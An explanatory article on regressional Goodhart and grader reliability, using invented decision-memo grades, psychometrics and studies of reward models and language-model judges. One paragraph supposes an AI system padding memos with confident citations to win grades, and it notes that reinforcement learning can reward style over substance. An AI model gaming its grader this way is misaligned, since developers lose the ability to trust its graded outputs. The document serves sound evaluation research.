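# Regressional Goodhart: how grader reliability limits the true gain from selecting on a noisy score

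## Why the highest-graded item is usually worse than its grade

Regressional Goodhart is the amount by which an item chosen for its high score turns out to be worse than that score. Any imperfect measure of quality contains some error, so selecting high scores favours items whose errors raised their scores as well as items with real merit. The problem affects breeders who choose parent animals by a measured trait, employers who hire on test results, and AI developers who use grades to select a system's outputs or train the system.

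Suppose an AI system writes decision memos, which are short documents that set out a choice facing an organisation and recommend an option. Reviewers grade each memo from 0 to 100 against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. When two reviewers grade the same memos separately, their grades correlate at 0.5, so they agree only partly. A correlation of 1 would mean that their grades rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 would mean that the grades have no linear relationship.

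### A grade as quality plus error

What the organisation wants is a memo that recommends the right option for sound reasons. Call this true quality, V. What it has is the grade, U. The difference between them is the grading error, X, so that

U = V + X.

"Error" here means anything that changes the grade without changing the quality, such as a reviewer's tiredness, a taste for a certain prose style, or a consideration that the rubric leaves out. It can be positive or negative. The reviewer reports only the sum of the quality V and the error X, so nobody sees either one separately.

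*Implementation Science Workshop*, which discusses programmes for patients who use a lot of health care, treats a measured value as the true value plus or minus some chance error. An extremely high blood pressure reading probably includes a chance error near the top of its range. The error is unlikely to be that high again, so a second reading is usually lower even if the patient has had no treatment, an effect called regression to the mean.

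The same thing happens with memos. The table gives invented grades for eight of them, along with each memo's true quality, which no one could observe in practice.

| Memo | True quality (V) | First reviewer's error (X) | First reviewer's grade (U) | Second reviewer's error | Second reviewer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +15 | 85 | −10 | 60 |
| B | 65 | +10 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| C | 75 | −5 | 70 | +15 | 90 |
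| D | 50 | +5 | 55 | 0 | 50 |
| E | 65 | −15 | 50 | 0 | 65 |
| F | 55 | −5 | 50 | −10 | 45 |
| G | 45 | +5 | 50 | +15 | 60 |
| H | 55 | −10 | 45 | −10 | 45 |

Each reviewer's errors average zero, so neither is lenient or harsh overall. The errors are uncorrelated with quality and with each other, and the two reviewers' grades correlate at exactly 0.5.

The first reviewer gave Memo A the highest grade, 85. It is the second best of the eight memos, but its grade is 15 points above its true quality, the largest error in any memo's favor. Memo C is the best, but it came third because the reviewer graded it 5 points too low. The three memos this reviewer graded highest have an average grade of 76.7 and an average true quality of 70, compared with an average of 60 for all eight. Choosing by grade did find better memos, but they were not as good as their grades suggested.

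The second reviewer gives the same three memos an average of 71.7. The four memos with the lowest first grades average about 49 with the first reviewer and 54 with the second, even though the memos did not change. A manager who had sent those four writers on a course between the two gradings might well credit the course for the increase. The pattern also holds if the second reviewer goes first. That reviewer's highest grade is 90, for Memo C, which the first reviewer gave 70.

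Although grading errors average zero over all the memos, they average above zero over the memos picked for their high grades. A grade of 85 might belong to a memo of quality 85 that received an accurate grade, or to a memo of quality 70 that received 15 points too many. An error of 15 points is rarer than an accurate grade, but memos of quality 85 are so much rarer than memos of quality 70 that the second explanation is more probable.

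Francis Galton worked this out in the 1880s with the quincunx, a device in which small balls fall through rows of pins and scatter left and right. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil explain his argument in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) by asking where the balls in an outer compartment at the bottom came from. Most came from nearer the centre, because there were more balls there to stray outward than there were at the far edge to stray inward. Galton wanted to explain why the children of tall parents were on average shorter than their parents, and why the parents of tall children were on average shorter than their children. A cause such as diet might explain one of these facts but hardly both, whereas regression to the mean explains both.

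*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello, 2026), a published reply to that essay, works through the height example with numbers that happen to fit the two reviewers. It supposes that parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches, and that their heights correlate at 0.5. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average.) The line that best predicts a child's height from a parent's has a slope of 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7. A parent of 70.2 inches is one standard deviation above average, and the predicted child, at 69.6 inches, is half a standard deviation above. By the same rule, a memo that the first reviewer places one standard deviation above average should land, on average, half a standard deviation above average with the second. For Memo A the prediction is 72.5, halfway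 back to the average of 60. Memo A actually received 60, which reflects bad luck in addition to regression. The rule predicts another grade, and estimating true quality takes a further step and a further assumption.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse" when someone starts using it for control. In the broader popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

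That maxim covers failures with different causes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align AI systems with human goals, distinguished four of them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Each involves a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. For the memos, the grade is the proxy and true quality is the goal. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, takes its examples from basketball, where height correlates with ability.

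In the regressional case, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. A random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably be worse at basketball than the best player, who in MIRI's example is only 6′3″. In the extremal case, very high proxy values occur in circumstances unlike those where people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up the sport. Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with their own goals, such as aspiring professionals who may lie about their height because they know scouts look for it.

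All of these could affect the memos. An AI system might pad its memos with confident citations because reviewers reward them, which would be an adversarial failure if the system were pursuing a goal of its own. It might produce memos so unlike ordinary ones that the reviewers' habits of judgement no longer apply. Or a manager might notice that good memos tend to have many headings and require more headings. None of this happened in the table, where the memos existed before anyone graded them, both reviewers were honest, every memo was of an ordinary sort, and the errors cancelled out overall. The shortfall required only some error in the grades and a choice made by grade.

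This is why Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four and say that "it cannot be avoided". That holds in their simple model, where the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, but it is too strong as a claim about every imperfect grade. A reviewer who knew how unreliable her impressions were could pull each grade towards the average by just enough to make her grades right on average, even for the top memo. She would still often put the wrong memo first. Graders can correct the overstatement in the winning grade, but no imperfect grader can avoid the loss compared with choosing on true quality.

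The word "collapse" also fits this mechanism poorly, because selecting Memo A doesn't change the relation between grade and quality. The expectation that a memo with a grade of 85 has a quality of 85 was already wrong before the selection, for every memo with so high a grade. In the extremal case, the relation itself changes. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the difference between the two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They add that the four mechanisms tend to appear one after another as optimisation grows stronger, starting with the regressional one, which even mild selection on grades is enough to produce.

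### Other names for the effect

Several fields found the same effect separately, and their names for it stress different things.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Three petroleum engineers described the effect in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little on offshore leases. Each company bases its bid on its own estimate of the oil in the ground, and the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has typically overestimated. As Shiffrin and colleagues note, the more bidders there are, the more likely it is that the winning bid is too high. Likewise, the more candidate memos there are, the more likely it is that one receives an outstanding grade by luck.

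Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a single decision maker, with no rivals, picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average before anyone chooses. Their simplest illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. The name "optimizer's curse" emphasizes the decision maker's disappointment and the temptation to blame it on a biased analyst.

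Researchers still often take the winning estimate at face value. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the past decade of the journal *Management Science*. By their count, 53 used an evaluation method whose results are inflated by the winner's curse. They also showed that the usual defences, including accurate models, randomised data and sample splitting, do not remove the problem even when combined. An organisation that reported 85 as the measured quality of its chosen memo would be making the same mistake on a smaller scale.

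A third name, "the tails come apart", concerns rank. The essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) discusses why the tallest people are not the best basketball players and the fastest servers are not the best tennis players, although height and serving speed do help. In its toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent traits. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Probably none of them is also exceptionally conscientious, because the group is so small. About 500 people are 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and a few of them will be exceptionally conscientious, so the richest person is likely to come from this larger group. For the same reason, Memo C in the memo table is truly the best but ranks third by grade. The essay adds that at an "R-square" of 0.5, a person 4 standard deviations above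 average on one trait should be only 2 above average on the other. This is actually true at a correlation of 0.5, the same as between the two reviewers, where the R-square (the correlation squared) is 0.25.

The highest-graded memo is still the best bet, as the essay says of the charity with the top estimate. Some memo further down the list may well be better, but we can't tell which one from the grades.

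### How AI developers select on grades

Developers of AI systems act on grades in two main ways. The first is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n outputs for one request, a grader scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest grade. If the eight memos in the table were attempts at the same request, best-of-n sampling with the first reviewer as grader would select Memo A. Sampling this way doesn't change the system, so its next eight attempts will be as mixed as these.

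In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the system's outputs, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs like the high-graded ones more probable and outputs like the low-graded ones less probable. After many rounds, the whole range of outputs has shifted towards whatever goes along with high grades. That may include better reasoning, but it may also include habits of style that raise the grade without improving the output.

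Training can require far more grades than human reviewers have time to give, so developers often automate the grading. A reward model is a neural network that they train on human judgements, commonly records of which of two outputs a person preferred, to predict such judgements for outputs that no person has seen. It produces a single number, which serves as the grade. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the output along with written instructions and returns a score or verdict.

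A rubric is a set of criteria that a grader, either a person or a language-model judge, can apply. For a decision memo, it might give points for setting out the realistic options, estimating what each would cost, and making a recommendation that follows from the evidence. A rubric leaves graders less room to disagree, but U can still differ from V, because a memo can earn every point and still recommend the wrong option.

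## Reliability, agreement between graders, and correlation with true quality

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers agree, but it wants to know how closely their grades follow true quality, which nobody observes. Agreement is the correlation between the grades that two reviewers give to the same memos. Reliability, λ, is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in grades that would repeat if an equivalent reviewer graded the same memos again. Accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between the grade and true quality, which psychologists call validity. Under the right assumptions, reliability can be calculated from agreement, and accuracy from reliability. If those assumptions fail, reviewers can agree closely even when their grades are a poor guide to quality.

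### From agreement to reliability

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, treats every score as a "true score" plus error. The term is misleading here, because a true score is only the average that an item would receive over endless gradings by equivalent graders. If all reviewers overrate confident prose, the "true score" of a confident memo includes the overrating. To keep this average apart from true quality, we can call it the consensus, T. One reviewer's grade is then

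U = T + E,

where E is whatever a single grading adds to the consensus or takes away from it, such as the reviewer's mood or personal taste. E averages zero and doesn't correlate with T. Reliability is the consensus's share of the variance in grades:

λ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²).

Suppose two reviewers grade the same memos independently, with errors E₁ and E₂ that both have variance σ_E². Their grades, T + E₁ and T + E₂, share only T, so their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, is σ_T². The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Since both grades have variance σ_T² + σ_E², the correlation between the reviewers is σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²), which equals λ.

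The true quality of the eight memos has a variance of 93.75, and each reviewer's errors have the same variance. Quality therefore makes up half the variance of each reviewer's grades, which is why the reviewers' grades correlate at 0.5.

### The ceiling on accuracy

If E is also unrelated to true quality, it adds nothing to the covariance between grade and quality, but it does add to the variance of the grade. Working through the same division gives

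ρ = √λ × (the correlation between T and V).

No correlation exceeds 1, so ρ cannot exceed √λ. At a reliability of 0.5 the maximum is 0.71, which is also the correlation between the first reviewer's grades for the eight memos and the memos' true quality. The maximum is higher than the agreement between reviewers because only one reviewer's noise affects a comparison with true quality, while both reviewers' noise affects a comparison of their grades.

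Personnel psychologists apply the same rule to supervisors' ratings of employees. In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defend an estimate of 0.52 for the reliability of one supervisor's rating. At that reliability, even a test that perfectly predicted employees' consensus ratings would correlate at only 0.72, the square root of 0.52, with one supervisor's ratings.

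With enough raters, researchers can check the rule against data. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency scores that 80 trained raters gave to 140 samples of second-language speech. The reliability was 0.371 for a single rater and 0.979 for the 80-rater average. From these figures, the rule predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62. This check compares one rater with the consensus because there was no separate measure of the speakers' true fluency.

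A grade's accuracy reaches the ceiling only when the reviewers' consensus matches true quality. If reviewers agree at 0.5 and their consensus correlates at 0.8 with true quality, their accuracy is 0.57. If the consensus correlates at only 0.5 with quality, their accuracy falls to 0.35. Better agreement cannot make up for a poor consensus. Raising agreement to 0.9 would increase accuracy only to 0.47, well below the 0.71 that the much noisier reviewers in the memo table achieve.

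The derivation also requires the reviewers to be interchangeable. Suppose a memo's quality is the sum of its financial soundness and its legal soundness, which are independent, and that an accountant grades only the finance and a lawyer only the law. Their grades don't correlate, which would put the ceiling at zero, yet each correlates at 0.71 with true quality. Critics of the 0.52 estimate similarly object that two supervisors may each reliably assess a different side of an employee's work. Shen and colleagues reply that a selection system serves the organisation and not one supervisor, so the part of the ratings that supervisors share is what matters. Their reply works if the organisation assigns reviewers at random. With equal numbers of accountants and lawyers in a large pool, two reviewers drawn at random correlate at 0.5 on average, which gives the correct ceiling of 0.71, but the calculated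 ceiling is still wrong for a fixed pair of one accountant and one lawyer.

### Errors that graders share

The more common danger for an organisation is that its reviewers agree because they share some of the same errors. Suppose true quality and grading error each have a variance of 1, and the errors of two reviewers correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both like confident prose and skip the appendices.

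Each grade has a variance of 2. The covariance between the two grades is 1.5, of which 1 comes from quality and 0.5 from the shared part of the errors. The grades therefore correlate at 1.5/2 = 0.75. True quality still makes up only half the variance of each grade, so each grade's correlation with true quality is √0.5, or about 0.71.

These reviewers grade no more accurately than the pair who agreed at 0.5, because all their additional agreement comes from shared error. An organisation that took 0.75 as the share of variance in its grades due to true quality would overstate that share by 50% and estimate accuracy at 0.87.

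The organisation could not detect the mistake from the grades alone, because two reviewers with small, independent errors could also agree at 0.75, and their accuracy really would be 0.87. To tell the cases apart, it needs evidence from outside the pool of reviewers, such as how the recommended decisions turned out. Averaging more reviewers from the same pool would reduce E but not the shared error.

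### Graders that agree with themselves

An organisation can also test a grader by having it grade the same memos twice. The "equivalent grader" is then the same grader on another occasion, so T includes all of that grader's stable tastes. At the extreme, a program that graded memos by their length would give identical grades every time, so its reliability and ceiling would both be 1, even though its accuracy might be zero.

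Human reviewers can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, two teams of senior pharmacists and physicians reviewed hospital charts for harm caused by medicines. Reviewers' agreement with their own earlier assessments ranged from substantial to almost perfect, but agreement between the teams was poor on whether a drug had caused harm at all. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 between the teams on that question, 0.38 on whether the harm was preventable, and 0.19 on causality.

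In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025, revised August 2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues had four language-model judges score 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, three times each, and compared the scores with the average ratings of a panel of counselling experts. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the quality it scored. For overall quality, reliability ranged from 0.51 to 0.82, and all four judges gave higher scores than the experts, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale.

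Uniform leniency would not harm selection, because it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. But some of the judges also changed the order. The experts gave an average of 2.39 to sessions from a counsellor model with minimal instructions and 3.22 to sessions from the same model with a structured prompt. GPT-5.5 gave 4.61 and 4.14 respectively, and Fable 5 gave 4.44 and 3.97, so both gave higher scores to the sessions that the experts scored lower. The judges' reasons often credited a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan, even where the session had little emotional depth. This error is repeatable, so running the judge more times does not remove it. That matters even more when developers train on the scores than when they select once.

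### Reliability depends on the pool of candidates

Reliability is a property of a grader and a set of candidates together. In the formula for λ, σ_T² measures how much the candidates differ in true quality. If they are all of similar quality, σ_T² shrinks while the reviewer's noise stays the same. Suppose the organisation discards its weakest and strongest memos, halving the standard deviation of true quality. The variance falls to a quarter, and reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Even if the consensus still equals true quality, accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.45. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

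Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt, which tend to resemble one another, so a grader's scores can correlate less with true quality there than across prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The two correlated at 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The judge's scores often reflected which prompts had drawn worse answers, but this doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

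The level of comparison can change reliability even more. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges on occupational tasks, estimates the reliability of its human ratings at 0.065 for distinguishing between tasks, 0.093 for occupations and 0.731 for families of occupations. Part of the rise is probably because averages for larger groups use more ratings. Anyone who quotes a reliability figure from such data needs to say which comparison it describes.

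### Noisy checks and the correction for attenuation

Researchers test a grader by comparing its grades with a gold score, the measurement they treat as true quality. Gold scores also contain errors, and these have quite different consequences from errors in the grades.

Because of the first reviewer's errors, the organisation chose Memo A over Memo C, whose true quality was 5 points higher. If the second reviewer only checks the choice afterwards, that reviewer's errors don't affect which memo is chosen. They also had little effect on the average, since the second reviewer's average score for the first reviewer's top three memos was within 2 points of the truth. Independent errors in a gold score tend to cancel in an average, although they may not in a small sample. They can still distort a count of how many memos pass a fixed mark.

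A noisy gold score does make the grader look worse than it is when the measure is a correlation. The first reviewer's grades correlate at 0.71 with true quality but only at 0.5 with the second reviewer's grades. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. To undo it, they divide by the square root of the gold score's reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the gold score).

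For the memos this gives 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71, the correct value. Shen and colleagues apply the same formula to hiring. Tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.37 with one supervisor's rating, and dividing by 0.72 raises this to 0.51. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe street scenes feel correlate at 0.262 with human ratings whose reliability is 0.525. The corrected correlation is 0.355, so noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of the low correlation.

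A fuller version of the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the two reviewers it gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. This is the correlation between the first reviewer's consensus part and true quality, which the reviewer's grades would reach if they had no noise. It is the wrong figure for judging a selection, because the organisation selects on the noisy grade.

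The correction is valid only if the errors in the grade and in the gold score are unrelated. In the example where two reviewers share errors and their agreement is 0.75, dividing by √0.75 raises the estimate from 0.75 to 0.87, further from the true accuracy of 0.71. The same condition applies to right-or-wrong judgements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a judge's error rates from imperfect human labels. The method requires that the human error rates are known and that, among items with the same true answer, the judge's errors are independent of the humans' errors. A judge that learned its standards from those same humans is unlikely to meet the independence requirement.

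The reliability figure must also come from comparable graders and comparable candidates. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) found that different supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and it recommends job-specific or local reliabilities over a general average. If the reliability figure is too low, the correction is too large, and corrected correlations can exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) resets such values to 1 and reports that underestimated reliabilities for short questionnaires inflated its corrected human correlations. When reliability is very low, the correction is very uncertain. For example, the interval that *Right Order, Wrong Scale* reports for its occupation ratings corresponds to a ceiling between about 0.14 and 0.40.

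Even a sound correction estimates only the correlation with the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right. The corrected figure can also mislead when a scorer is compared with people. The automatic scorer of spoken fluency had a corrected correlation of 0.83, but *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* warns against using that number as the human standard, since a single trained rater reaches 0.60 to 0.62. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) likewise keeps separate ceilings for a typical human rater and for an ideal model that knows the consensus. In the memo example, the correlation with a single reviewer is 0.5 for another ordinary reviewer and 0.71 for a flawless grader. A judge at 0.6 would therefore beat the human level but still fall well short of a flawless grader.

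Ranking several graders against the same gold score requires no correction, because dividing every correlation by the same number doesn't change their order.

### Kappa, intraclass correlation and pairwise accuracy

Studies of graders seldom report λ or ρ under those names. The closest common statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates λ, the share of variance in grades that comes from differences between the items. Some published ICCs describe a single grader and others describe the average of several graders. The ICC for the average is always higher if the graders agree at all. Some forms of the ICC also count differences in leniency between graders as error, while others ignore them. A reviewer's leniency doesn't change the ranking when that reviewer grades every candidate, but differences in leniency add noise when different reviewers grade different candidates.

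Kappa measures agreement on categories such as pass and fail. It takes the proportion of items on which two graders agree, subtracts the proportion expected by chance, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. With several ordered categories, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and with quadratic weights it is usually close to an ICC.

The conversion from kappa to reliability no longer holds when the pass mark changes. If the two reviewers' grades follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.5, and half the memos pass, the reviewers agree on 67% of verdicts and kappa is 0.33. With the same grades but only the top tenth passing, agreement rises to about 86% but kappa falls to about 0.25. Percentage agreement is the least informative of these figures, because graders who pass very few memos will agree on nearly all verdicts.

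*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that a squared correlation of 0.2 between judges and humans, or a correlation of about 0.45, roughly corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43. Kappa and the correlation are close for pass/fail verdicts because they are equal when both graders pass the same proportion. The correlation between the underlying grades is usually higher than both.

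Pairwise accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which the grader prefers the better item, and developers commonly use it to test reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived its relation to λ for normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed error. They solved their equation numerically, but it also has a simple form:

pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, with ρ = √λ.

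At a reliability of 0.5, the accuracy is 75%. The table lists all the equivalent figures for two reviewers whose grades correlate at 0.5, assuming normal distributions and independent errors.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability, or ICC for one reviewer | 0.50 |
| Correlation of one reviewer's grade with true quality | 0.71 |
| Pairs of memos that one reviewer puts in the true order | 75% |
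| Pairs of memos that both reviewers put in the same order | 67% |
| Pass/fail verdicts when half the memos pass | 67% agreement, kappa 0.33 |
| Pass/fail verdicts when a tenth of the memos pass | 86% agreement, kappa 0.25 |

Real graders depart from these equivalents. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar pairwise accuracy led to noticeably different output quality when developers used them for selection or training. Ties cause another problem. The judge that Landesberg tested used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. When the scores differed, its ranking agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%. The formula converts these two accuracies to correlations of 0.53 and 0.16, but the measured correlation within prompts was 0.27.

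### How well expert reviewers agree

Clinical case review is the best-studied counterpart to grading memos, because hospitals have long asked professionals to judge the quality of care from patients' records. *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) compared grading with and without a detailed checklist. Thirty-eight reviewers in nine English hospitals assessed the records of 692 patients with heart failure or chronic lung disease. For each record, the reviewer first rated overall quality of care on a ten-point scale, then assessed the same record against 33 or 37 explicit criteria.

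Reviewers of the same profession had an ICC of 0.46 to 0.52 on the overall judgement, almost the same as in the memo example. On the proportion of criteria met, the ICC was 0.61 among non-clinical audit staff, 0.74 among nurses and other clinical staff, and 0.88 among doctors. Doctors were far more reliable with a checklist than without one, but the two methods measured different things. Reviewers can more easily agree on whether a record mentions a particular test than on whether the care was good, and the study had no independent measure of good care to compare either score with. Agreement on the overall judgement was poor or absent across professions, so doctors and nurses seem to have applied different standards.

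The study of adverse drug events provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. The two teams could hardly agree on causality, but they reached a kappa of 0.85 on the severity of harm, which they classified using five explicit categories. They had a manual, a standard form and training for the whole review, so general structure had not been enough for the harder questions. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, in which structured reviews were seldom as reliable as their designers expected. It cites an average weighted kappa of 0.31 from a meta-analysis by Goldman and a range of 0.32 to 0.70 from a systematic review by Lilford and colleagues.

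Some high agreement figures come from reviewers who were not independent. In *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland*, reviewers sat side by side, could discuss their queries, and agreed on at least 90% of items. Discussion may well improve the verdicts, but it also makes the reviewers' errors more alike. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* notes that discussion improves agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs. Agreement measured after discussion therefore probably overstates how well an outside reviewer would reproduce the result.

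Research on job performance has produced much larger samples. The estimate of 0.52 that Shen and colleagues defend comes from a 1996 meta-analysis of 40 samples with 14,650 ratings. The 2024 meta-analysis, which used 132 samples and a method that gives large studies less weight, estimated 0.65.

Recent figures for experts who grade written or AI-generated work cover a wide range:

- In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), human evaluators rated language models' interpretations of excerpts on three criteria. The ICC for one evaluator was 0.49 to 0.55.
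- In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded essays with a Korean writing rubric. For organisation, the ICC was 0.62 for one reader and 0.83 for the average of all three. For content, even the average of three reached only 0.62, and agreement was lower still on creativity and natural phrasing.
- The counselling experts in the study by Kiuchi and colleagues had single-rater ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on four qualities and 0.03 on the fifth. They had no joint training in how to apply the scales.

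An agreement of 0.5 is thus realistic for one expert making an overall judgement. Explicit criteria can raise it a good deal, mainly for features a reader can check, such as a decision memo's headings and cost estimates. The soundness of the memo's recommendation can't be checked in this way.

### How well language-model judges agree

Language-model judges often agree with each other at least as well as experts do. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 judges on three datasets. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on each of the two datasets with human reference labels, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, where the reference labels came from GPT-4. *RoPoLL* attributes the higher figure to judges learning from similar rubrics and therefore giving similar scores. If that is right, much of the extra agreement could be shared error, like the error that raised the two reviewers' agreement from 0.5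 to 0.75.

A small study of Thai bar-exam essays shows where such agreement can arise. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers. The average weighted kappa between two models was 0.71, about one and a half times the average between two examiners. Most of the gap came from three answers on points that the grading regulations did not settle. Without them, the two panels were almost equally consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The models agreed on the disputed answers while the examiners split, but this is weak evidence that the models graded them correctly, because those answers had no settled standard. Fifteen answers are also too few to show how common the pattern is.

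Comparisons with experts come closer to measuring accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with those of medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the lowest were mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts graded on several dimensions. Whether 0.69 is a good result depends on how noisy the experts' scores are. It would be almost the highest correlation possible with a single reviewer from the memo example. If the
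experts were a large panel whose average was nearly free of noise, a correlation of 0.69 would leave about half the variance in the panel's scores unexplained.

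## How much true quality selection buys: the formula from breeding and personnel selection

A single reviewer's grades correlate at 0.71 with the true quality of the memos. How much better the organisation's chosen memos will be depends on this correlation, on how widely the memos differ in quality, and on how selective the organisation is. Animal breeders and personnel psychologists separately worked out the same formula for this gain before 1950.

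### From one grade to an average gain

If a memo's expected true quality rises in a straight line with its grade, the line passes through the average grade and the average quality, and its slope is the covariance of grade and quality divided by the variance of the grade. The covariance is ρσ_Uσ_V, so the slope is ρσ_V/σ_U. A memo graded d points above average therefore has an expected quality ρ(σ_V/σ_U)d points above average.

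Individual memos will be better or worse than the line predicts. If the organisation keeps many memos and chooses them by grade alone, these differences cancel out, and the average quality of the chosen memos lies on the line at their average grade. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, used this step to work out what employers gain by hiring on test scores. By the definition of selection intensity, the average grade of the chosen memos is i standard deviations, or iσ_U points, above the average of the pool. Putting iσ_U in place of d removes σ_U from the expression:

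mean gain in true quality = i · ρ · σ_V.

A second form holds if grading error is independent of quality. The error then adds nothing to the covariance between grade and quality, which is simply σ_V², so the slope of the line is σ_V²/σ_U². This is the share of the variance in grades that comes from true quality, and with independent errors it equals the reliability. Hence

mean gain in true quality = λ × mean gain in grades.

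If reviewers share some of their errors, λ includes the shared error, so this second form overstates the gain. The version with ρ is still correct, but ρ is harder to measure.

In the memo table, the slope is 0.5. Memo A's grade is 25 points above average, so its expected quality is 72.5, and its actual quality is 70. The three memos graded 50 have an expected quality of 55, which matches their actual average. The first reviewer's top three memos have grades averaging 16.7 points above the mean, so their expected gain in true quality is 8.3 points. Their actual gain is 10, because with so few memos the differences between actual and expected quality don't cancel completely.

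### Keeping the best fifth

Suppose the organisation has a large pool of memos, quality and error are normally distributed, and it keeps the 20% with the highest grades. The selection intensity i is then the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, divided by the fraction kept. The cutoff for the top 20% is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.28, so i = 0.28/0.2 = 1.40.

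At a reliability of 0.5, quality and error contribute equal variance, so σ_U is √2 × σ_V, or 1.41σ_V. The average grade of the kept memos is therefore 1.40 × 1.41 = 1.98σ_V above the pool average. Half of that difference is grading error, so their average true quality is only 0.99σ_V above the pool average. Selecting with a perfect grader would have raised it by 1.40σ_V.

If the large pool had the same average and spread as the eight memos, the kept memos would average 79 in grade and 70 in true quality. The best fifth by true quality would average 74 in true quality.

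The next table gives the same calculation for stricter and looser selection. All gains are in units of σ_V.

| Share of memos kept | Gain with a perfect grader (equal to i) | Rise in grades at λ = 0.5 | Rise in true quality at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 2.92 | 1.46 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 3.77 | 1.88 |

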